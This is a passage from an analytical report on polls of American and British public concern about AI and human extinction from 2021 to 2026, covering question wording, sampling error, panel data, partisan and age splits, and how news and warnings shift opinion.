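Much of the disagreement comes from the middle answers. Of the 63% in Politico's poll, 26 points are people who chose "moderate". Without them, 37% saw a significant risk or near-certainty, ten points more than the 27% in The Argument's poll who called extinction likely. The strongest answers are closer still, with 20% telling Yahoo/YouGov that the destruction of humanity was very likely and 17% telling Politico's pollster that it was almost certain. Adding "moderate" or "somewhat" to the strongest answer can double or triple a headline figure without misreporting anything.

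Timing probably explains only a little of the difference between the polls. If all four had measured the same belief, the share of people holding it would have halved between October 2025 and June 2026, then more than doubled in the next 15 weeks. YouGov's repeated question about extinction shows no such drop between June 2025 and the following spring. Quinnipiac also asked the same question before and after The Argument's poll. In March 2026, by Roser's account, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did.

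Some rise in concern by September is still plausible. Politico's pollster ran its survey after industry figures had issued public warnings, and the headline of YouGov's 18–21 September survey, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also suggests a rise. Quinnipiac's repeated question is about daily life, so its flat result doesn't rule out a rise in fear of extinction. Timing may therefore have added several points to the two September results, but it is very unlikely to explain the whole 36-point gap between Politico's 63% and The Argument's 27%.

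YouGov's 2025 surveys show the effect of the question even more clearly, because the same company ran them all. In late June, 43% were concerned that AI would end the human race. In mid-August, 16% named it among the likeliest causes of extinction, and in late October, 53% said AI was likely to destroy humanity. A reader who took these as three measurements of one opinion would wrongly conclude that fear of AI fell sharply after GPT-5's release and then returned.

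### Sampling error for a change

A poll's margin of error usually applies to one percentage in one poll. A change between two polls has a larger margin, because chance affects both. At the usual 95% level, the margin is

1.96 × √(D₁p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + D₂p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

where p is the share giving an answer, n is the number of respondents and D is the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sampling method increase the variance of a survey estimate. If opinion stays the same, about 19 in 20 pairs of polls will differ by less than this margin.

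The design effect matters because pollsters count some people more than others. If too few young men respond, those who do get larger weights, and the result depends more on the opinions of a few people. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, the weights ran from 0.052 to 5.115, so one person could count almost 100 times as much as another. The weights averaged 1, with a standard deviation of 0.851. A standard approximation puts the design effect at 1 + 0.851², or about 1.72. The 1,128 respondents therefore gave about as much precision as a simple random sample of 654. This raises the margin of error from 2.9 points to 3.8, the figure YouGov published.

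The result on YouGov's extinction question rose from 43% in June 2025 to 45% in spring 2026. YouGov reports 1,112 respondents for the first survey and 1,099 for the second. With a design effect of 1.7 for both, the margin of error for the change is 5.4 points, so the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 7. For a two-point change to exceed its margin of error, each survey would need more than 8,000 respondents.

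The earlier rise, from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, is less clear. If the March survey was about the same size, the margin of error for the change is 5.3 points, so the six-point rise only just exceeds it. Someone who looks through 20 questions on which opinion hasn't changed should also expect about one to show a change larger than its margin, and that question is the most likely to make headlines.

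Published margins of error aren't always comparable. Politico's ±2.2 points is exactly what a simple random sample of 2,064 people would give, with no allowance for a design effect. A design effect of 1.7 would raise it to about ±2.8. The ±3.4 points that Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) gave for 1,316 adults in May includes the design effect, so part of the Politico poll's apparent advantage in precision comes from how the two polls calculated their margins.

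### Opt-in panels, probability samples and joined-up trends

These margins cover only chance differences in who was sampled. They are valid only if the pollster selected people at random, or if weighting has made up for the lack of random selection. YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, which anyone can join. Weighting can give such a sample the right mix of ages, education levels and past votes, but it can't guarantee that a 30-year-old graduate who joins survey panels thinks about AI as other 30-year-old graduates do.

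In a probability sample, the pollster chooses whom to invite. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated telephone numbers, while other organizations recruit standing panels at random, mostly by mail. Roser used only these kinds of polls in his comparison of American attitudes to AI, and gave an example of how opt-in polls can go wrong. In one, a fifth of American adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. When Pew put the question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% did. Such errors matter most for rare and extreme answers, so an opt-in poll is less reliable for the share who call human extinction "almost certain" than for the share who feel mixed about AI.

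People who decline to answer can bias even a randomly selected sample. For a July 2026 survey, AP-NORC (2026) drew names at random from its panel, but only 24.9% of the households originally approached had joined the panel, and 29.7% of the members invited completed the survey. The cumulative response rate, the product of the two, was 7.4%. People who care about technology may well be more willing to answer, in which case even a careful poll will be somewhat off. This bias distorts a trend less if it stays constant, which is more likely when one organization repeats the same method.

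That is the main reason not to join different pollsters' numbers into a line. The line would mix changes in opinion with changes in:

- the population, since The Argument polled registered voters, YouGov often polls adult citizens, and Quinnipiac polls all adults;
- the setting, since people may answer a live interviewer on the telephone differently from a web form;
- the answers on offer, since 37% took the middle option in Pew's 2026 question about concern and excitement, and a poll without a middle option would have pushed those people to one side.

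Question wording can change even within one organization's series. Roser notes that in 2021 Pew introduced its question with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" instead of "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew reports the answers as one trend, which may be reasonable because the answer options stayed the same, but the first measured change in opinion is less certain than the later ones.

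### The same people, four months apart

Panel surveys, which question the same people again, avoid several of these problems. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, covers two rounds of interviews with US adults, 1,330 in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. The center interviewed 1,241 people both times. It published both the change between the full samples and the average of each person's own change.

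| Answer | Spring | Summer | Change between samples (95% interval) | Average change within person (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes new data centers in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |
| Supports new data centers in their area | 21.3% | 14.4% | −6.9 (−10.8 to −3.1) | −7.1 (−10.1 to −4.0) |
| Thinks the government regulates AI too little | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
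| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |

The formula above, with a design effect of 1.67, gives a margin of about 4.9 points for the change in opposition to data centers between the two samples. Opposition rose by 11.8 points, far more than that, so chance is a very poor explanation. Pessimism about AI's expected impact fell by 2.4 points, well within its margin of about 4.8, so chance could explain the fall. Pessimism may still have changed, because a survey of this size is too small to rule out a fall of seven points or a rise of two.

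The within-person figures are more precise because subtracting each person's spring answer from their summer answer removes lasting differences between people. Someone who dislikes all new construction, for example, probably disliked it in both seasons. If people's spring and summer answers have a correlation of r, the margin is multiplied by about √(1−r). With r at 0.5, a margin of 4.9 points becomes 3.5, close to the published interval for data centers. The average changes differ slightly between the two methods, partly because 89 people from the spring didn't return and 79 new ones joined in the summer.

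An average change still conceals how many individuals changed their answers. Give each person +1 for moving into opposition to data centers, −1 for moving out of it and 0 for staying put. The average of these scores is 0.125, but 12.5% moving in and nobody moving out would produce that, and so would 40% in and 27.5% out. The width of the interval helps to choose between the possibilities, because more movement in either direction makes the scores more variable:

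share who changed ≈ n × (standard error)² ÷ design effect + (average change)²

For data centers this gives 1,241 × 0.0181² ÷ 1.67 + 0.125², so about 26% of people switched, with roughly 19% moving into opposition and 7% moving out. The same calculation for AI's expected impact gives about 27%, with roughly 13% becoming negative and 14% no longer negative. These are rough estimates, since the design effect for changes may differ from the one for levels. But they suggest that about as many people switched on each question, though most of the switches on data centers were toward opposition while those on AI's impact nearly cancelled out.

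The center also published test-retest correlations, which show how closely people's summer answers followed their spring ones. A correlation of 1 would mean everyone kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean the first answer didn't help predict the second. The correlations were 0.55 for views on local data centers, 0.56 for how much people had heard about AI, 0.64 for its expected impact on the country and 0.66 for how often they used it. If nobody's real opinion of AI's impact had changed, a correlation of 0.64 would mean about 36% of the variation in answers was noise. Some opinions surely did change, so the share of noise is probably lower.

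Answers to the two questions that aren't about opinions suggest that much of the change is noise. The share of people who said they had heard a great deal about AI fell from 27% to 23%, even though no one can have heard less in total than before. The share using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, which is more than sampling error would readily explain. School and summer holidays might account for some of that drop, especially among people under 30, where it was largest, but reported daily use fell in every age group, including people over 65. Some people may have applied a stricter standard the second time, and a shift like that in how people answer can produce a statistically significant change.

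Because individual answers are unstable, the people who are most worried in one survey will tend to be less worried in the next, even without reassuring news or a market rally. Suppose a group's answers about AI's impact are one standard deviation more negative than average. If the correlation between the two surveys is 0.64 and the population as a whole hasn't changed, the group will on average be only 0.64 standard deviations more negative the next time, losing about a third of its extra pessimism. This is called regression to the mean, and a report that "the most worried Americans are calming down" should allow for it. The least worried group will also move towards the average, so comparing the two groups is a quick way to check for this effect.

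The large and solid change in the Annenberg data was in opinion about building data centers nearby, which people may object to because of electricity bills, water use or noise. It wasn't a change in perceived existential risk. The data would support the headline "Americans turn against AI data centers" but not "Americans grow more afraid of AI", because answers to the broader question on AI's impact moved slightly the other way.

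### A checklist for headlines

A headline saying that opinion on AI risk has shifted should be backed by answers to the same question from two different dates. Differences between groups at one date don't show a change. For example, the figures given under YouGov's September headline about rising concern are that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious. These figures all describe one point in time, so on their own they don't show whether concern rose.

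1. Find the full wording of both questions, including the answers on offer. Look for a new definition, an added "could", a missing "not sure" or a different number of permitted choices.
2. Name the harm and the measure.
3. Check that the same organization polled the same population in the same way both times. If not, look for another series that did.
4. Split the headline number into its parts. A rise made up entirely of "somewhat" or "moderate" answers is weaker than a rise in the strongest answer.
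5. Multiply the published margin by 1.4 to get the margin for a change between two polls of similar size. For typical polls of about 1,100 people, be wary of any change under six points, and check whether the published margin includes the design effect.
6. Be stricter with subgroups. Annenberg's summer sample had 157 independents, so a change among them has a margin of about 14 points.
7. Ask how many other questions the pollster repeated, and whether they moved too. One mover among twenty may be luck.
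8. If the pollster questioned the same people twice, look for the average change within person, and don't treat every changed answer as a changed mind.
9. Wait for a third reading if the change is close to the margin. A real shift may fade as well, but a chance result will usually shrink or disappear at the next poll.

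## What repeated surveys of the public show from 2021 to 2026

Most surveys of Americans' views on AI cover a single point in time, so comparable long-run data are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*. Four series come closest to showing a trend in attitudes to AI in general and to extinction. Pew Research Center and YouGov each run one, and Gallup runs a third with Bentley University. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the latest results from that third series. The smallest series comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with public awareness of existential risk, and appears in its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

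| Series | What the figure counts | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Adults more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life | 37% (November 2021), 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023), 51% (August 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| YouGov | Adults very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025), 45% (spring 2026) |
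| Gallup | Adults who think AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Participants who name AI, unprompted, among three likely causes of human extinction | 7% (December 2022), 12% (April 2023), 15% (April 2024), 24% (December 2025), 34% (2026) |

In the first three series, the 2026 result is within one point of the first result for 2023. By those measures, the public as a whole is about as uneasy now as it was three years ago. The series differ on what happened in between, and opinion within some groups changed a lot even though the totals were steady.

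### A jump in 2023 and a plateau since

The fastest change in any of these series was a 14-point rise, in less than eight months, in the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) records the rise between consecutive surveys on 12–18 December 2022, within three weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and 31 July–6 August 2023. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the margin of error for a change between two surveys the size of Pew's latest is about 2.5 points. Most of the newly concerned seem to have previously felt equally concerned and excited, since the share in that group fell from 46% to 36%, while the share who were mainly excited fell from 15% to 10%.

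Since then the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5's poor reception and the executives' retreat on jobs did not lastingly change it. But Pew asks this question only once a year, in summer. The June 2025 survey ended about seven weeks before GPT-5 came out and the next began ten months after, so Pew would have missed a change in mood that lasted through the autumn and then faded.

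### The fall and recovery in concern about extinction

Concern about extinction has changed more, both rising and falling. The first figure in the series, 46%, is unusually well tested. It comes from a large one-day poll in April 2023, in which YouGov (2023) asked about extinction right after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have primed people to worry. YouGov then polled 1,000 adult citizens with the questions in a different order. This second poll asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did. The level of concern was again 46%.

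By November 2023, concern stood at 43% in a YouGov poll of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the lowest result, from a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults between 27 November and 3 December 2024. The table compares the main changes with their margins of error, using a design effect of 1.7 for every survey.

| Period | Change in concern | Margin of error for the change |
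|---|---|---|
| April to November 2023 | −3 points | 3.0 |
| November 2023 to late 2024 | −7 points | 4.6 |
| Late 2024 to June 2025 | +7 points | 5.3 |
| Late 2024 to spring 2026 | +9 points | 5.3 |
| April 2023 to spring 2026 | −1 point | 3.9 |

The fall and the recovery both exceed their margins of error. Measuring from the lowest point slightly exaggerates the changes, because chance usually helps produce the lowest result in a series. But a new sample in March 2025 gave 37%, so one odd sample can't be the whole explanation. YouGov has asked the question in five surveys of roughly 1,000 to 1,100 people, counting the second poll of April 2023. If opinion had never changed, results would differ this much only about once in several thousand repetitions of the five surveys.

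Differences between the surveys are a more serious worry than chance. The 2023 results include two short polls, whereas in spring 2026 the question came at the end of a long questionnaire, after people had rated AI's effects on privacy, weapons and jobs. Rating those first could have raised their concern. But when YouGov varied the question order in 2023, it made no difference, so order is unlikely to explain a swing of seven to ten points.

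Most of the swing was probably among people with mild views. The share who were very concerned was 18% or 19% in 2023, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in spring 2026.

### What could have justified less concern in 2024

AI progress wasn't slow in 2024, so it doesn't justify the fall. By Redwood Research's figures, the length of task that models could manage doubled about twice that year. The safety resignations at OpenAI that May also gave people little reason to worry less.

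A better reason for less concern is that nothing terrible happened. In the spring of 2023, some people may have expected disaster within a year or two, and by the end of 2024 they had good reason to reconsider. But an uneventful 18 months is much weaker evidence about extinction over the rest of the century, and YouGov's question has no deadline. This explanation also doesn't explain well why concern rose again, by six points, between March and June 2025. An uneventful year remains evidence after it ends, so concern should have stayed low until something alarming happened.

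Other attitudes to AI also became more negative over the same months. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March, 41% in April and 47% in June 2025. Between March and June, the share with little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information rose from 43% to 50%. It is hard to think of one piece of evidence that would make AI look both less accurate and more likely to kill everyone. Unreliable systems could be dangerous, but many people would take frequent errors as a sign that AI is still too weak to take over. A general dislike of AI would shift all three answers in the direction they moved.

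Even that explanation may be too specific to AI. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, 53% about a pandemic doing so and 52% about climate change. YouGov didn't repeat those questions in late 2024, when they would have worked as a control. If concern about nuclear war had also dropped by ten points, the explanation would have to be broader than AI. For example, the presidential election three weeks before the late-2024 survey might have made the winner's supporters more optimistic in general and given the loser's supporters more immediate worries.

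The most likely explanation for the fall seems to be that attention faded after the warnings of 2023. This fits the timing and doesn't assume that anyone discovered something reassuring. The polls alone can't confirm it, since they didn't record how much people had recently read or heard about extinction.

### Why the series disagree

In Gallup's surveys, the share who thought AI did more harm than good also fell and then recovered, from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The eight-point rise is larger than the margin of error for the difference between two surveys of more than about 500 people each, assuming the usual design effect. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% over the last year but remained higher than in 2023 or 2024.

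Pew's flat trend looks inconsistent with this, but the timing of the surveys may explain part of the disagreement. YouGov's two low results, in late 2024 and March 2025, fall in the ten-month gap between Pew's surveys of August 2024 and June 2025. By the time Pew asked again, YouGov's figure was already back at 43%, so Pew could have missed a real dip that winter. Timing can't be the full explanation, because Gallup describes two years of improving attitudes, and Pew's figure had barely moved by August 2024.

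The questions also measure different things. Someone can feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and still think it does as much good as harm. In 2026, 52% of Gallup's respondents said it does equal good and harm, so a slight shift among them can change the "more harm" total a lot. Concern about extinction differs even more from these general attitudes. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about it, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Yet in June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, and 27% a negative one. Many regular users evidently like AI and also worry that it could end the human race.

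The Existential Risk Observatory's series differs most from the others because it has only risen. The group asks people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk. This measures how readily AI comes to mind as a threat, so it can rise even if the number of people concerned about extinction does not. YouGov's figure for concern was about the same in spring 2026 as in 2023.

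The Existential Risk Observatory recruited 300 participants for each survey through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. With samples that small, the latest rise, from 24% to 34%, has a margin of error of about 7 points even without a design effect. The rise from 12% to 15% between April 2023 and April 2024 is well within its margin of 5.5 points, but the full increase from 7% to 34% is far too large to be chance. The evidence for the title's further claim that "the curve is steepening" is much weaker because, allowing for sampling error, awareness rose by 3 to 15 points in the 20 months before December 2025 and by 3 to 17 points since. The group calls this part of its conclusion speculative. It also warns that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that the 34% means little by itself.

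Another poll supports that warning. In August 2025, 16% of YouGov's respondents picked AI from a list of likely causes of extinction. Four months later, 24% of the Prolific participants named it even without a list. Some opinion may have changed, but people who do paid online studies probably also think about AI more than most Americans do. If that difference had stayed constant, the trend would still be informative, but the difference may have grown because people who work online have had more and more to do with AI.

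The author suspects that faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer" with heavy media coverage caused the latest rise. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey can't separate their effects.

### Evidence from Britain

Repeated surveys in other countries help show whether a change in opinion depends on American politics. The 2023 jump did not, since it also appeared in Britain. Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and in the first survey 5% chose robots or AI. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that the share suddenly rose after six years of tracking, by 10 points from its level in February 2022. British concern about extinction therefore rose over roughly the same period as the American unease that Pew recorded. The launch of ChatGPT and the public warnings that followed reached both countries, so they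 are better explanations than anything peculiar to the United States.

As in America, opinion then seems to have levelled off. When Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI concerned risks to humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of its impact on everyday life, such as jobs and society. Those figures had barely changed since earlier in the year, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*.

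The 2024 drop in American concern about AI has no clear British counterpart. The research company Public First surveyed over 2,000 UK adults that year and compared their answers with a similar survey from 2023. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) reported in July that curiosity was still the most common feeling about AI, but worry, anxiety and fear had all increased. If reassuring evidence about AI had emerged in the first half of 2024, it should have calmed people in Britain too. The comparison is loose because Public First asked about general feelings and finished months before YouGov's lowest American result.

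British opinion of AI seems to have become more negative in 2026, much as American opinion did in Gallup's surveys. YouGov ran the headline *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, and Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that UK adults increasingly think AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

### Young adults moved in two directions

Americans under 30 have changed their views of AI more than the country as a whole. They have become much more negative about it in general but, according to YouGov's figures, much less concerned that it will end the human race.

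| Question | Under 30, 2023 | Under 30, 2026 | All adults, 2023 | All adults, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 42% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 30% | 47% | 40% | 39% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 60% | 43% | 46% | 45% |

The general souring is the better established of the two trends because Pew and Gallup found it separately. In Pew's surveys, the share of young adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. With 500 young adults in each survey, the margin of error for a change between surveys would be about 7 points, so the 16-point rise over two years is very unlikely to be chance. The steady pace suggests a gradual cause, such as growing experience of AI at college and work, more than a reaction to any single product or warning.

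Between 2023 and 2026, about a quarter of adults under 30 turned 30, and younger people replaced them. For this turnover alone to produce Pew's 13-point rise in concern among this age group, the newcomers would have to be 52 points more likely to be concerned than the people they replaced. Most of the rise must therefore come from young adults who changed their answers.

Since the national totals stayed flat, other people must have become less negative. In Pew's surveys, they were mostly aged 50 to 64. The share of that age group who were more concerned than excited fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Gallup's figures imply something similar. If under-30s make up about a fifth of adults, the share of everyone else who saw more harm than good must have fallen by five or six points. The totals therefore don't show that the young and the late-middle-aged moved by more than ten points in opposite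 directions over three years.

The fall in young adults' concern about extinction from AI is based on fewer people, 282 in the spring 2026 survey. The 17-point fall still exceeds the margin of error, which is about 12 points if about 200 of the 1,000 respondents in April 2023 were under 30. Over the same period, concern among people aged 65 and over rose from 30% to 44%, which removed an age gap that both of YouGov's April 2023 polls had found. Part of that gap had little to do with AI. In 2023, 62% of under-30s and 29% of over-65s told YouGov they were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, so a decline in young people's general fear of extinction could account for much of the fall in their concern about AI.

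Young adults' new hostility to AI seems to concern everyday harms more than extinction. Pew Research Center notes that they are the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves, and that they largely think it will make connection and creativity harder. In Gallup's surveys, the share of under-30s with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in one year. These findings are not evidence about whether AI will cause extinction, and a headline about young people's growing "fear of AI" would misrepresent what they fear.

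### The split between liberals and conservatives

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Even if each survey had included only 300 liberals, the margin of error for the change would be about 10 points, so the 19-point rise among liberals is almost certainly real. Conservatives' views could have shifted by several points either way without the polls detecting it.

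The split between liberals and conservatives seems to be recent. An October 2025 study by the research group Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, and that demographic factors together explained only 8% of the differences between people. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned about extinction, a four-point gap with a margin of error of about 10 points. Harris and Trump voters differed by only five points. Because party and ideology aren't the same, liberals and conservatives may already have differed that spring without a gap showing up between the parties. But if three in ten adults are liberals, a 19-point rise among them would add nearly six points to the national figure, which that spring was one point below its April 2023 level. Either other groups had become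 less concerned by then, or much of the rise among liberals came later.

A split like this counts against shared evidence as the main cause, since shared evidence should have raised concern on both sides. The comparison is unusually informative because liberals and conservatives started only three points apart. If only 10% of conservatives had been concerned at the start, most of the others might have been too far from "somewhat concerned" for any news to change their answer. But 45% were already concerned, so it is harder to explain why the same news would move almost none of the rest.

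Group cues are a simple alternative explanation. People often take their position on an unfamiliar issue from politicians and commentators they already trust. Conservatives had heard the Trump administration's AI adviser dismiss "Doomer" narratives, and liberals had reason to dislike a technology whose leading companies they associated with that administration. Such cues could shift opinion within a few months of an election campaign, even if the evidence had not changed.

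However, people can respond rationally to the same news and still end up with more different views. Suppose two people each put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. One thinks it would be 5% under strict regulation and 15% without it, and considers the two outcomes equally likely. The other thinks regulation makes no difference. If the government then rules out strict regulation, the first person should raise their estimate to 15% and the second should stay at 10%. Liberals generally expect more from regulation and had less confidence in the people then running the government, so the same events could have given them more reason to worry. The two sides may also have seen different news, and each could have responded sensibly to what it saw.

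On some other questions, the parties have moved in the same direction. Republicans still have the most trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, but their trust also fell the most in the year to 2026, from 41% to 35%, according to Gallup. Whatever made people warier of AI companies affected Republicans too, even though following their party's leaders would have made them less wary.

The split is more likely to come from people taking cues from their political group, or from differing trust in government, than from a common response to new evidence about AI. Those two explanations are harder to tell apart, because both predict that if a Democrat won the White House, liberals would relax and conservatives would become alarmed. It would help more to ask each side how soon AI will surpass human intelligence. If they agreed on the date but disagreed about extinction, that would suggest they share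 a view of the technology but differ over whether anyone will control it. Pollsters could also show everyone the same warning about AI, attributed to a Republican for half the sample and to a Democrat for the other half. If conservatives became concerned only when the warning came from a Republican, its content could not explain the difference.

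## How product releases, warnings and news coverage move opinion

It is risky to credit a shift in opinion to whatever dominated the news that week, as commentators usually do. When Pew surveyed Americans in December, two to three weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, concern about AI was only one point higher than a year earlier. It rose 14 points over the next eight months, a period that also included the letter calling for a pause and Hinton's resignation from Google. Someone who saw only the December survey would have concluded that the launch had no effect on opinion, while someone who saw only the August survey might have credited the launch with the whole increase.

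### Testing the effect of a single event

The minimum is the same question asked shortly before and shortly after the event. A comparison question, on something the event should not affect, then helps to remove changes in people's general mood:

effect = change in answers about AI − change in answers to the comparison question

If concern that AI will end the human race rises from 45% to 53% in a month with a widely read warning, while concern about nuclear war doing so rises from 60% to 65%, subtracting the second rise from the first gives an estimated effect of three points for the warning. The subtraction also makes the estimate less precise. With polls of about 1,100 people, the margin of error is about 5.4 points for each change and about 7.6 for the difference between them, if answers to the two questions are unrelated. People who fear one catastrophe tend to fear others, which narrows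 the margin for the difference, but rarely enough for a three-point effect to exceed it.

Good comparison questions are hard to find. Questions about nuclear war or a pandemic, provided neither is in the news, would work better than questions about technology in general or data centers. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* includes a general question about "a technology" ending the human race, but many people may be thinking of AI when they answer it. Opposition to data centers is a poor comparison because a warning about AI might harden it.

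It also helps to know whether opinion was already changing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) covers two rounds of interviews, in February–March and June–July, both before the warnings of September 2026. A third round would show whether people changed their answers faster after the warnings than before them. A fourth, some weeks later, would show whether any change lasted.

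Attention data show whether an event could have reached enough people to move opinion. Google Trends, for example, scores searches for a term from 0 to 100, where 100 is the busiest point in the chosen period. The scores show when interest rose and how quickly it fell, but not how many people searched. If searches were already climbing a week before the event, something else probably started the rise. For news coverage, the share of all articles that mention AI extinction is a better measure than the number of such articles, which also rises when outlets publish more overall.

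Even a persuasive warning can move national opinion too little for a poll to detect. If one adult in five hears about it, and one in ten of them becomes concerned as a result, the share of all adults who are concerned rises by only two percentage points. A flat poll is therefore weak evidence that a warning failed to persuade the people who heard it.

### Why these tests fail

The most common problem is that several events happen in the same month. A poll at the end of the month can measure their combined effect, but it can't separate the effect of each event unless an earlier poll fell between them or they reached different people. There is usually other AI news in the months just before and after a major release or resignation.

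Pollsters often add a question because a subject is suddenly in the news, so they have no results from before the event for comparison. The Quinnipiac University Poll's September 2026 release, for example, opened by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents and then reported how many people feared for human survival. It gave an earlier result for its question about harm in daily life but none for the question about survival.

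Rumors and previews may change opinion for months before a product release, so a reading taken the week before the launch already includes some of the effect. A disappointing launch can then look as if it reduced concern when it only ended a burst of excitement.

News can also change who answers surveys. If a frightening story makes worried people more willing to respond, measured concern will rise even if nobody has changed their mind. Finally, anyone who notices a bump in a chart and then looks for a cause will nearly always find a plausible one, because something alarming or reassuring happens in AI almost every week.

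### Three accounts of how news moves opinion

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in 1972, using environmental problems as his main example. At first, only specialists care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. Their enthusiasm declines as they realize how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Attention moves to another issue, although the original problem usually gets somewhat more attention than it did before the alarm, and any new agencies or laws remain. Downs thought the cycle was typical of problems that don't hurt most people most of the time, which describes extinction risk until a catastrophe begins. But he also thought that interest fades when a problem stops being exciting, and AI companies keep producing new and sometimes alarming systems,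 which could restart the cycle before it finishes.

Agenda-setting is the idea that news coverage influences which issues people consider important more than what they think about them. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues that voters called most important matched almost exactly the ones that their news sources covered most. But editors could have been covering what their audience already cared about. Shanto Iyengar and colleagues later addressed that objection in experiments where they edited television newscasts. Viewers who saw extra stories about a problem came to rate it as more important.

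Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk in 1988 to explain why some risks that experts consider minor cause a strong public reaction while larger ones cause little. In their account, information about a danger passes through scientists, journalists, campaigners, politicians and friends, any of whom can make the danger seem bigger or smaller. The public's reaction then has further effects, such as lost sales, new regulations and distrust of an entire industry.

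| Account | Prediction for AI after a major warning | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | Concern jumps, then fades over months as people see what slowing AI would cost, even if the danger is unchanged | Concern stays at its peak for a year or more without fresh alarms |
| Agenda-setting | More people name AI as a top issue, while their estimates of the risk change little | Estimates change but AI's rank among issues does not |
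| Social amplification | Groups react differently depending on who passes the warning on, and effects spread to laws, trust in companies and building projects | Groups that trust different people react alike |

All three explanations could be partly right. Concern about extinction fell in 2024, after the warnings of 2023, as the issue-attention cycle would predict. The later split between liberals and conservatives fits social amplification better.

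Coverage of Politico's September poll shows how a message can change as people repeat it. The poll found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The Anadolu news agency's summary, carried by The Express Tribune, rounded this up to "about two-thirds". Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* described the poll as covering the odds that AI will lead to human extinction, dropping the "could". Both changes are small, but they make the public sound more alarmed, and people may become more worried when they hear that most others are.

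### What experiments have measured

Experiments avoid the problem of simultaneous events because researchers control what people see. The best evidence on news stories comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which tested whether extinction warnings divert attention from present harms such as bias and misinformation, as critics often argue. Its three online experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions about either extinction risk, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the writing consistent across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

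Reading about extinction risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A 0.25-point rise would result if a quarter of readers moved up one point and the rest did not change their ratings. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

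The stories did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than an existential disaster, and more likely to do so.

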